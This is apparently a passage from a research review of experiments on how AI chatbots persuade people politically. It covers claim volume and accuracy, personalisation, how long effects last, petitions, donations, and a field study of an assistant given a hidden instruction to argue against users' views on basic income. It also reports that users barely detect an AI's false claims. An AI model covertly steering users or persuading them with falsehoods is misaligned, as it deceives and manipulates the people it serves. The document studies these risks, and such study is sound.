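The unrestricted AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the limited, slower version only tied with them, at 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). People exchanged about as many messages with the slower AI as with the fast one, so the lead didn't disappear simply because they lost patience.

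Several results suggest that the limit made the AI less persuasive because it gave less information. The limit cut the number of claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only 6 or 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness and was a better predictor than the number of words. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

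The case isn't complete, because the limit reduced length, speed and the number of claims together. Long, instant replies may also give people less chance to think of objections. A 294-word answer that arrives within a second is plainly from a machine, so the limit could also have reduced people's deference to computers. Participants did rate the slower AI as more human. But deference is unlikely to explain much, because Costello and colleagues found large effects on conspiracy beliefs even among people with little trust in AI.

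The debaters' increase of 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, took them from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The limited AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than they were, so the debaters' claims must have been stronger, or something besides claims must have helped them. Humans may therefore persuade more with each claim, while an unrestricted AI persuades more overall by making eight times as many.

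### What does a large number of claims do?

Even if volume is the cause, it could work in at least three ways, and Hackenburg and colleagues say their data don't distinguish between them. Suppose an AI makes 37 claims to Tom, the invented voter, and one is that the incumbent voted to close the hospital where Tom's wife works.

Each of the many claims, including the one about the hospital, might lower his opinion of the incumbent slightly, and together they might lower it a lot.

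Alternatively, the claim about the hospital might change his mind while the other 36 have no effect. Making more claims then helps because it raises the chance of including one that persuades him. If each claim had a 5% chance of persuading him, 12 claims would have a 46% chance of including one that did, and 37 claims would have an 85% chance. An AI that already knew about Tom's wife could be as persuasive with one sentence.

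Or Tom might see a long list of claims and assume there must be a strong case behind it, without weighing any of them. Irrelevant claims would then work about as well as relevant ones, and the AI wouldn't need to know anything about Tom.

Costello and colleagues provide some evidence that AI doesn't persuade simply by making many claims. When they told their AI to be brief, it wrote about half as many words and made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. Beliefs fell by 13.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the longer version. The difference could be due to chance, but the interval around it rules out the shorter version being more than about 1.5 points less effective. If each claim had added 0.30 points, as in the 2025 experiments on political opinions, making 8.5 fewer claims would have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. Costello and colleagues think that finding the right counterevidence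 may matter more than the amount.

A conspiracy theory may be a special case, because a believer often has a particular piece of evidence in mind and a good reply can address it directly. Opinions on taxes or immigration may rest on many smaller considerations. In the 2026 study, the brief AI still made more claims than the limited AI, and extra claims may add little beyond a certain number. Researchers could test the explanations by giving everyone the same few strong arguments and giving half of them many true but weak ones as well. If the weak arguments made no difference, the number of arguments would be an unlikely explanation for the AI's persuasiveness.

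### Can listeners tell which claims are false?

Participants in the 2026 study barely noticed when an AI made more false claims. After each conversation, they rated whether their partner had lied or made things up, and these ratings had almost no relationship with the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). False claims also contributed as much as true ones to people's sense that they had learned a lot.

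True and false claims had about the same association with persuasion. The total number of claims was a better predictor of a group's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. This could be because people are impressed by the number of claims, or because they weigh every claim carefully but cannot check it during a 14-minute conversation.

Some AI models in the study were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A campaign that cared only about persuasion would have little reason to pick an accurate model, because voters would be unlikely to notice the difference.

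## Does tailoring arguments to the individual help?

Tom's wife works at the hospital, so an argument about it changes his mind. An AI agent could find that argument in several ways. It could buy a record of his age, address and household, and guess that he cares about local services. It could ask why he supports the incumbent and argue against the reason he gives. Or it could open with a general argument and respond to his replies, as people do in any conversation.

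People call all three "personalisation", but experiments have mostly tested the effect of giving a persuader information about someone beforehand. A chatbot without that information still responds to each reply. An experiment can therefore find that advance information adds almost nothing, even if responding to people is a large part of why a conversation persuades them.

### The value of a head start

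The most precise estimate comes from the 2025 experiments on British political opinions, where Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of tailoring. They put the participant's opening rating and written reasons into the model's instructions. They trained models on conversations accompanied by those answers and nine personal details, such as age, gender and party. They also trained a reward model to use all this information when choosing between replies.

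Together, the tailoring methods added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an improvement of about 5%. No method added more than one point in any experiment. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added about five times as much as tailoring did.

This benefit is small, but it comes only from knowing a person's views before the conversation starts. Someone who had written that nuclear power stations take too long to build would probably have said so in the conversation anyway. The experiments don't show how much less persuasive a chatbot would be if it ignored what people said.

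Lin and colleagues came a little closer to testing whether tailoring helps in a Polish experiment, where they told some chatbots not to personalise. These chatbots changed people's intended votes about as much as the standard version. However, the estimate for the standard version was uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points.

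One result favoured personalisation. The standard chatbot made Trzaskowski's supporters more likely to vote, but the effect was 5.2 points smaller (1.0 to 9.4) with the non-personalised chatbot, enough to eliminate it. The effect was also 3.6 and 6.0 points smaller with the two other restricted versions, one of which avoided facts. Since three different restrictions all seem to remove the same effect, the standard group's result may have been unusually high. Among Nawrocki's supporters, telling the chatbot not to personalise made no detectable difference.

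### Messages for a type of person

Interest in microtargeting, the use of personal data to tailor political messages, grew after the 2016 American election. Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked on Donald Trump's campaign, had obtained the Facebook data of about 50 million people and claimed it could exploit their psychological weaknesses. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) judge that the firm's early claims were most likely exaggerated.

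Ben Tappin and colleagues tested a simpler form of tailoring, choosing from a set of existing adverts. According to MIT News' *Study*, they started with more than 23,000 people and showed some of them adverts about immigration reform or universal basic income. They used the results to train a model to predict which advert would work best on whom, then tested its choices on over 5,000 new people. Choosing adverts by a single trait, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the advert that had done best overall. Adding more traits, up to four in total, brought no further gain. The benefit differed greatly between the two issues and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

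This is a real advantage, but the campaign would need to test its adverts on thousands of people. A language model seems to let the campaign skip this testing, because it can write a new message for each person based on what it has already learned about people like them. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 on four issues, including digital privacy and support for NATO. Some participants read a message written for their own traits, some read one written for the wrong traits, and others read one written without any personal data.

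| Message | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Written without personal data | 6.20 |
| Tailored to the reader's traits | 4.83 |
| Tailored to the wrong traits | 3.12 |

The gap between the first two rows could be due to chance, so the experiment shows neither a benefit nor a harm from tailoring. Messages tailored to nine traits did no better than messages tailored to one. But messages tailored to the wrong traits did clearly worse than general ones. A campaign that tailors messages using outdated or guessed information about voters could therefore lose votes.

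In the table, correct tailoring looks better than incorrect tailoring, though this gap could also be chance, but it looks no better than a good general message. The second comparison is the one that should matter to a campaign, because it can always send the general message.

Simchon and colleagues showed British participants ten real political adverts from Facebook. Participants rated an advert as slightly more persuasive when it matched one of their personality traits, openness to new experiences. When ChatGPT rewrote the adverts to appeal to people with high or low openness, matching still helped, but less than half as much. When GPT-3 rewrote them, the effect was small enough to be chance.

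Simchon and colleagues estimate that this kind of tailoring would persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000. They count someone as persuaded when that person's rating of the advert passes the middle of a five-point scale, and they didn't measure whether anyone's political opinions changed. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, adds that ratings varied far more between adverts and between people than with how well the two were matched. Simchon and colleagues also cite work by Sandra Matz and colleagues as evidence that tailoring to moral values can succeed, for example by arguing for climate action in terms of fairness or loyalty.

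Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three reasons why GPT-4's tailoring failed. The best arguments on an issue may appeal to nearly everyone. GPT-4 may also misrepresent what particular groups believe, or may write stereotyped messages by treating everyone in a group as its most typical member. The last two problems might shrink as models improve. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, they agree with the two critics that the result doesn't rule out effective personalised persuasion by AI.

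### Does responding to people help by itself?

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared messages and conversations in two experiments with about 3,700 Americans in total, one about immigration and the other about teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's opinion in one of four ways: a general message, a message tailored to their background, a six-turn conversation that made direct arguments, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change.

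The researchers expected the effects to increase in that order, but the two messages and the direct conversation worked about equally well. Most of the effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points of the scale, and the experiments could have detected differences of about 1.5 points. The direct conversation did no better than the general message, even though it was interactive and GPT-4 knew the participant's background.

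This seems to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that conversations had an advantage of about 3 points over messages. One possible reason for the difference is that Argyle and colleagues' four approaches made similar arguments. When they had another model summarise the main argument in each message or conversation, the summaries largely overlapped across the approaches. In Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, the conversations had room for more information than the messages, which may explain their advantage.

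The motivational interview comes closest in these experiments to testing responsiveness alone. GPT-4 drew out participants' thoughts and replied to them, but offered no new information or arguments. This was often the least effective approach, and it had no detectable effect on opinions about immigration. The result suggests that responsiveness isn't enough without new information or arguments. The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from responding to objections with good evidence, and six short turns may have been too few to show one.

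### When personal data seemed to help

The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 Americans debated GPT-4 or another person in writing for ten minutes. In half of its debates, GPT-4 received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Some human debaters received the same details about their opponents.

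The researchers then compared how likely participants were to move towards their opponent's side. The figures below show changes in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent, relative to debating a person who had no personal data about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
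| Person with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% compares GPT-4 with a human, so it does not isolate the effect of personalisation. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 does, and dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives odds about 49% higher with personal data. That would be a substantial benefit, but each version took part in only 150 debates, and the difference was barely statistically significant (P = 0.04). The estimate from Hackenburg and colleagues is based on tens of thousands of conversations.

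The debates also differed from ordinary persuasion because Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned participants a side to defend, whatever they believed. People tended to move towards the side they had defended, except when they debated GPT-4 and it had their personal data. The measured advantage may therefore come partly from GPT-4 stopping people from convincing themselves. A campaign chatbot usually talks to people who are defending their own opinions or not defending any.

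Another difference is that GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each of three stages. A chatbot that can write more may make the argument about Tom's hospital by chance, so knowing which argument to use helps more when a chatbot can make only a few.

Salvi and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this idea. GPT-4's writing style was much the same with and without personal data, so they suspect that the data changed which issues it raised. But limited space probably isn't the whole explanation, because the chatbots studied by Hackenburg and colleagues averaged only 5.6 factual claims per conversation, and personal data hardly made them more persuasive.

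### Arguing against the belief that matters

A person's age and party are weak clues to why they hold an opinion, and asking the person is more direct. In *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), accepted by the *American Political Science Review* under a later title, Velez, Liu and Clifford had a language model ask people about an issue they cared deeply about and the belief most central to their view of it. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to read an argument against this "focal belief", an argument against a relevant belief the person hadn't mentioned, or an unrelated placebo text.

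Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they addressed, but arguments against the focal belief changed people's overall attitude more, and the change lasted longer. This could help explain why people in fact-checking studies often accept a correction but keep their opinion. If Tom supports the incumbent because he thinks she protects local services, he might accept that she raised taxes and still vote for her. Evidence that she failed to protect the local hospital would weaken his reason for supporting her.

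The result is compatible with the small benefit that Hackenburg and colleagues found from telling a model people's reasons in advance. Their non-personalised chatbots could still discover those reasons during the conversation, whereas Velez, Liu and Clifford compared an argument that addressed the person's main reason with one that addressed something else. Addressing the main reason can therefore matter a great deal even if telling the model about it in advance adds little.

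Campaigns probably have to find that belief separately for each person. Cruz, Keating and colleagues (2026) tried to find it for a whole audience by mapping which concepts were central to how its members thought about an issue. Across four studies, they found no evidence that messages about central concepts are more persuasive than messages about peripheral ones. Their two mapping methods also gave different results for which concepts were central.

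Choosing the right issue may matter more than choosing the right argument about it. In a working paper, *Issue-Based Microtargeting*, Liu and Velez used AI to write audio adverts for a hypothetical election and compared them with a cost-of-living advert that had been among the best performers in 2024. Adverts tailored to personality or to demographic traits such as age had mixed results. Adverts about an issue the person had named as important raised support for the candidate by over 10 percentage points more than the cost-of-living advert did.

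That gain would probably be smaller in a real election. A hypothetical candidate has no record, so an advert can give them a strong position on whatever the voter cares about. A real candidate may have said little about the issue or taken a position the voter dislikes. The result still suggests that an agent should ask people what matters to them before arguing.

### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

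A chatbot could also adapt to signals that people don't intend to send. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets each had four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size. People moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position in those conversations than in the other half, on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07).

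The study doesn't show that the measurements caused the difference. In each conversation, the chatbot had either both the measurements and an instruction to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, or neither. The instruction may have changed the chatbot's manner whatever the measurements were. On average, the chatbot asked questions in 68% of its replies when it had both and 92% when it had neither. Wei and colleagues could separate the two explanations by giving the chatbot the same instruction with somebody else's measurements. Few campaigns could obtain such measurements from voters anyway.

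### Tailoring and selection are different

A campaign may still gain from choosing whom to target, even though tailoring has added very little in the largest tests. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their result as support for theories in which responses vary little, but tailoring and selection depend on different kinds of variation. Tailoring helps if the most persuasive argument differs from person to person, whereas selection helps if some people are easier to persuade than others.

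The effect of an argument on a person can be divided into four parts:

effect = overall average + how responsive the person is + how strong the argument is + how well the argument suits that person

Tailoring uses the last part, while selection can succeed on the second part alone. Suppose two towns each have equal numbers of older and younger voters, and a campaign has two arguments. Each number is how many scale points an argument would move a group.

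| Town and voters | Hospital argument | Tax argument |
|---|---|---|
| First town, older | 12 | 8 |
| First town, younger | 2 | 0 |
| Second town, older | 12 | 2 |
| Second town, younger | 2 | 12 |

In the first town, the hospital argument is better for everyone, so tailoring gains nothing. Using it on everyone moves people by 7 points on average, while using it only on older voters moves them by 12. In the second town, tailoring raises the average from 7 points to 12. Both groups then respond equally, so selecting one of them gains nothing.

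An experiment on tailoring in the first town would find no benefit, even though older voters were at least six times as responsive. Argyle and colleagues found a hint of this pattern. Some groups were easier to persuade than others, but within a group the approaches generally worked about equally well. Most of these groups had fewer than 160 people for each approach, so the study could have missed sizeable differences. The experiments on tailoring don't show that selection works either, because none of them tested whether an AI could identify responsive people in advance.

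A 5% improvement from tailoring would raise the expected change in vote by a similar proportion for everyone, so it would hardly change the order in which an agent contacted people. Buying personal records just to tailor arguments would be hard to justify, especially if some of the records were wrong. The agent could instead ask voters for their reasons during the conversation, which costs almost nothing.

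## Do the effects last, and do they change what people do?

Nearly all the effects described so far come from questions people answered within minutes of a conversation. A campaign gains nothing if the change fades before the voter casts a ballot, or if it never leads to a vote. Several research teams have questioned participants again weeks or months later, and two projects have measured what people did as well as what they said.

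### What remains after weeks or months

| Study and topic | Time to follow-up | Effect at first and later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 3 weeks | 0.168, then 0.101 standard deviations | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), British politics | 1 month | Reported only as a share | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | 5 weeks | 0.363, then 0.206 on a five-point scale | 57% |
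| Lin and colleagues, Harris against Trump | Over a month | 2.9 points out of 100 at first | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), British policy | Median of 10 months | 12.9, then 1.9 points out of 100 | 14% |

The first row comes from a side experiment in which Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced account. The last row has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the contests between AI and human persuaders rated the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's remaining effect was small but probably real (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3 points). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance.

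The effects of human persuasion also fade. When Chen and colleagues showed people a video of a teacher arguing for the same immigration policy, its effect fell from 0.349 to 0.196, almost exactly matching the chatbot's decline. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that AI persuasion fades faster, since the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. There was some reason to expect faster fading, because long, instant replies leave people less time to think of objections, and psychologists have found that opinions formed with less thought tend not to last as long.

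### Where the "third" comes from

The figure of a third for the American presidential experiment is less certain than it looks. Lin and colleagues measured how far each person had moved during the conversation, then estimated how much of that movement remained at the follow-up, rather than comparing people who had talked with opposing chatbots. The estimate was 0.34 (0.23 to 0.44), so someone who had moved ten points would typically have kept about 3.4.

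Regression to the mean can look like lasting persuasion. Suppose a woman whose usual rating is 40 carelessly answers 30 the first time, then answers 40 after the conversation and again a month later. In the data, she appears to have moved ten points and stayed there, though the chatbot had no effect on her. Adjusting for people's first answers, as Lin and colleagues did, does not remove this problem. The simulations they ran to justify the method assume that the first answers contain no such errors.

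Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids the problem. By that measure, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, though the true figure could be zero. Lin and colleagues prefer their own method because a direct comparison is unlikely to detect an effect that has shrunk so much. They are right about that, but it also means the experiment can't show how much of the effect on preference lasted.

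The results for intended votes are inconsistent. At the follow-up, people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked with the pro-Trump chatbot (0.4 to 5.5), about the same as on the first day. The corresponding effect for Trump had fallen from 2.2 points to 0.0 (−2.5 to 2.6). Nothing about the two candidates obviously explains why one effect would last and the other disappear, so chance is the more likely explanation.

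### People who don't come back

The follow-ups lost about 16% of participants in the American experiment, 31% in the ten-month study and 34% in the immigration study. If the people who leave differ from those who stay, the results can be misleading. For example, if a chatbot persuaded half the participants and irritated the rest, and the irritated ones ignored the second invitation, the follow-up would mostly count people the chatbot had persuaded.

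Researchers usually check whether people in each group were equally likely to return for the follow-up. People in the American experiment were, and in the ten-month study those who had talked with an AI returned at about the same rate as those who had talked with a human. Similar return rates are reassuring, but the remaining groups could still differ if different kinds of people dropped out of each.

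As a stricter check, Lin and colleagues assumed that everyone who failed to return had gone back to their original opinion, which lowered their estimate from 0.34 to 0.25. Hackenburg and colleagues gave extra weight to returning participants who resembled the missing ones, and calculated how far uneven drop-out could have distorted the comparison between AI and humans. The AI remained ahead in both checks. No adjustment can recover the views of people who would never join a paid survey.

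### Why the studies don't form one curve

The five results can't be read as a single trend over time, because their topics, countries, AI models and scales all differ. They don't even fall in order, since 57% of the effect remained after five weeks in one study and about 40% after a month in another. An opinion about college fees for immigrants may last because people hear little more about the subject, while they keep hearing news about a presidential candidate.

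If an effect lost 43% of its size every five weeks, as the immigration result suggests, less than 1% would remain after ten months, but the ten-month study found 14%. Perhaps most of a conversation's effect fades quickly and a small part lasts, as might happen if people forget most of the arguments but remember one. Or the British policy conversations may have been more memorable. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people who had the same conversation to follow-ups after a day, a week, a month or a year. Asking the same people each time would be cheaper, but might remind them of the conversation.

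The eight-week field experiment offers one hint that the effect may fade within days. Covert arguments for or against a universal basic income had an effect of 0.099 standard deviations among people whose chats had offered an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the last survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous seven days. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this as cause and effect, because what people chose to talk about determined which group they were in.

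### When to make contact

Because the effect fades, a campaign has a strong reason to talk with voters close to when they vote. Suppose talking with 100 people gains 5 votes if they vote the same day, and 40% of the effect remains after a month. The same conversations held a month earlier would gain 2 votes. The invented campaign that paid about $74 a vote would then pay about $184. Where people vote early or by post, the best time to talk depends on when each voter fills in the ballot.

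An AI agent is better suited than a team of volunteers to the final week of a campaign, because it can hold thousands of conversations at once. But Kalla and Broockman found that general-election voters are hardest to persuade close to the election, and people reached earlier have time to forget, as happened with the Obama campaign's calls. This trade-off is smaller in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns.

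An agent could also talk with responsive voters early and again just before the vote. It is unknown whether a second conversation would restore the effect, add to it or merely annoy people. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research.

### Petitions and small donations

Measuring opinions later shows whether a change lasted, but not whether anybody acted on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, October 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether people act, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both.

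Each participant talked with an AI for about seven minutes. The AI tried to get them to sign one of ten real petitions, on subjects including nuclear weapons, facial recognition, the voting system and the treatment of pigs, except in a control group, which discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. To sign, people had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed all these steps.

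In the first experiment, the persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. The second experiment, which used newer models and instructions designed to produce action, raised it by 19.7 points, or about one extra signature for every five conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments on petition signing, including some with face-to-face canvassers, and found that their own effects were comparable and often larger, though the earlier studies varied widely.

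The effects on other actions were smaller. People in the first experiment gave an average of 8p more to the organisation from a bonus of between 50p and £4. They could also earn money for it by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. The conversation added only 2.3 clicks, and that increase depended on a single petition about child poverty. Signing a petition takes a minute and is free, so the effect on signatures is weak evidence of how far AI could move people to do something tedious.

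### Changing minds and prompting action

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI versions that changed opinions most collected the most signatures, and found no sign that they did. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

Taken alone, these correlations are weak evidence because there were so few versions to compare. The true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from about −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. But the same few versions were enough to show clearly that support for the petition rose more where participants said they had learned more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85). How much they said they had learned had no such relationship with signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

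Instructing the AI to supply facts about the issue, which had worked best in the 2025 experiments on opinions, was again among the best ways to raise support for a petition. But it produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, leading them through a series of growing commitments added 20.6, and letting the AI combine all the strategies added 23.7. The range is fairly narrow, and even the least effective strategy worked, so a campaign that wanted signatures would gain more from reaching people than from refining its strategy.

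One reason for the split is that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures came mainly from those who did. An agent trying to persuade people would therefore choose different targets from one trying to mobilise them. If the mobilising agent measured its success by changes in opinion, it would pass over supporters who only needed prompting to act. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but they did check that opinions didn't change less among supporters simply because their ratings had less room to rise.

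### A fundraising contest

Political canvassers and fundraisers are paid to get people to act, so Hackenburg and colleagues also compared an AI with them. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants exchanged written messages with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. Participants then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

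People who had talked with the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus than a control group did (16.6 to 26.0), or about 21p more each. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6). The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

The canvassers had to type, though they were used to asking for money in person, and the £1 was money participants had only just received. The contest also doesn't show why the AI did better. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven kinds of appeal the researchers asked about, including emotional appeals it had not been told to use, but they may have given it high marks for everything because they felt convinced.

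About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation, and the AI's lead had shrunk from 14.7 points to 1.4 (−2.2 to 5.0). This hardly matters for charities and petitions, which keep the donations and signatures they already have. But an election campaign that talks to someone in September needs their vote in November, when they may no longer want to act.

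### From a signature to a vote

Voting differs from the actions in these experiments in effort and privacy as well as delay. Participants signed or donated on the same screen, moments after an AI had urged them to. A voter has to remember, find the time and perhaps travel, with no chatbot prompting them. Because voting is private, someone who signs a petition to seem consistent with what they have just said can still vote however they like.

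Habit makes it even harder to change how people vote. Many have voted for the same party for decades, whereas most have never seen a given petition until they are asked to sign it. Ruth, the invented voter who always returns to the incumbent's party, might sign a petition to save the hospital after ten minutes with a chatbot and still vote as she did last time. But habit and publicity make it easier to prompt people to vote than to do something unfamiliar, because the date is widely known and many already intend to go.

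Researchers can check turnout against official records, as they did in the 2006 text-message trial, but they can't check vote choice that way. No published study appears to have checked turnout records after AI conversations. Velez and colleagues recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, but they measured opinions in surveys, and their chatbot argued about basic income rather than voting.

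Without voting records, studies rely on how people say they intend to vote. Stated intentions are useful for comparing randomly assigned groups, and they are closer to actual votes than policy ratings are. If people who talked with one chatbot are more likely to say they will vote for Carney than people who talked with its rival, the conversation has at least changed what they expect to do, or what they are willing to say.

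Stated intentions to vote are a poor guide to turnout. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the typical participant already rated their chance of voting at or near the top of the scale, which left little room to show that a chatbot had raised it. A small rise in the average answer could also come from people who were going to vote anyway and now feel slightly surer. By the follow-up, the differences between the groups in stated chance of voting were too small to distinguish from zero.

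It is feasible to run an experiment large enough to test whether chatbots raise turnout. If about 60% of participants would vote anyway, researchers would need roughly 19,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 2 percentage points. Half would talk with a chatbot that encouraged voting, and half with one that discussed something else. The petition experiments were nearly that large. Researchers would need fewer participants if they knew who had voted in earlier elections.

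Vote choice is harder to test. Researchers could interview people after the election, but they would again be relying on what people say. Or they could offer the chatbot in randomly chosen precincts and compare the official vote counts there with the counts in other precincts. Those counts would include everyone who ignored the offer, so even a very persuasive chatbot would have no detectable effect unless a good share of each precinct's voters agreed to talk with it.

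## What happens when people use chatbots in ordinary life?

In almost every experiment described so far, researchers chose the topic of conversation and paid people to take part. At home, people mostly use chatbots for help with things other than politics, such as planning meals or applying for jobs. Velez and colleagues designed their eight-week field experiment, published in November 2026, to measure how much persuasion is possible when people use chatbots this way.

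The main concern was the companies that run chatbots. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. That was easy to notice, but a company could instead quietly tell its chatbot to favour one side of an issue, and users might never find out.

### An assistant with a hidden instruction

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters, and 4,423 of them enrolled. Each got an assistant built for the study, with the usual features of a commercial chatbot, including web search and voice. It ran on the model DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences, so the new assistant had some information about them from the start.

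Participants spent about four weeks getting used to the assistant by doing paid tasks such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. On 4 August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For 1,422 people, the assistant now had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. Another 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

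The hidden instruction allowed the assistant to mention basic income only when the conversation already touched on a related subject, such as jobs or taxes, and then only once and briefly. A second AI model looked for remarks that seemed forced, and the system deleted any it found in the last paragraph of a reply. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subjects they liked.

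Basic income was meant to be an easy issue on which to persuade people, because few Americans have firm views on it, it has supporters in both parties, and it relates to many everyday subjects. AI companies might also want to steer people's views on it, because some of their leaders see it as a response to jobs lost to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, chairs a non-profit that has studied it.

### Eight weeks against one conversation

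About 81% of each group completed the final survey. The covert arguments had moved people 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points.

Velez and colleagues also treated one question, about paying every adult $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal, counting supporters as yes votes and everyone else as no votes. The covert arguments shifted this hypothetical vote by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

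The covert arguments may have had no effect. The researchers had planned to test only for movement in the intended direction, and that result was statistically significant (p = 0.025). A test for movement in either direction would have given a p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold. None of the seven weekly surveys during the study showed an effect, though each asked only one question about basic income. Even the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.069 standard deviations, is only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

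The comparison favours the open conversation in one respect, because people answered the questions straight after it, while a covert remark might have come weeks before the survey. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have measured how much of each effect remained, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

### How many people the argument reached

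Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, the researchers then added an economic news story to the assistant's daily digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. These changes raised the share to 60%, which would have taken another 11 weeks at the earlier pace.

The first obstacle was that people seldom discussed topics that gave the assistant a chance to raise basic income. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. Some issues that matter more in elections would have been even harder to raise, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. The second obstacle was that the assistant usually didn't raise basic income even when it had the chance. Participants averaged about 18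 conversations in which it might have done so, and it did in 11% of them.

The 0.034 figure is an intent-to-treat effect. It compares everyone assigned to the covert assistant with everyone who wasn't, whether or not the assistant ever mentioned basic income to them. This keeps the comparison fair, because the people who heard the argument were those who talk to a chatbot about money and work, and they may differ from others in many ways. The drawback is that the average includes people who never heard the argument.

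Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who were reached by dividing the average effect, 0.034, by the share reached. Among those who completed the final survey, assignment to the covert assistant raised by 51 percentage points the share who heard it argue its side at least once. (That is less than 60% because some mentions of basic income didn't argue the assigned side.) Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.07, and the published figure is 0.068 (0.000 to 0.136). The method assumes that the hidden instruction affected opinions only through these arguments. If other mentions of basic income also moved people in the intended direction, 0.068 is too high.

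Low exposure can explain only part of the shortfall. If everyone reached had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. Low exposure therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and weaker messages cut what remained by more than 80%.

### Why the remarks did so little

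When the assistant covertly raised basic income, the sentences that named it came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who heard any arguments heard fewer than three on average. If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, as the experiments on British political opinions suggest, a couple of sentences in a conversation about something else leave out most of what makes it persuasive.

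The effect was larger among people with a recent opening, so forgetting probably contributed too. But even among people with an opening in the last 24 hours, the effect adjusted for exposure was only 0.14 standard deviations, two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation.

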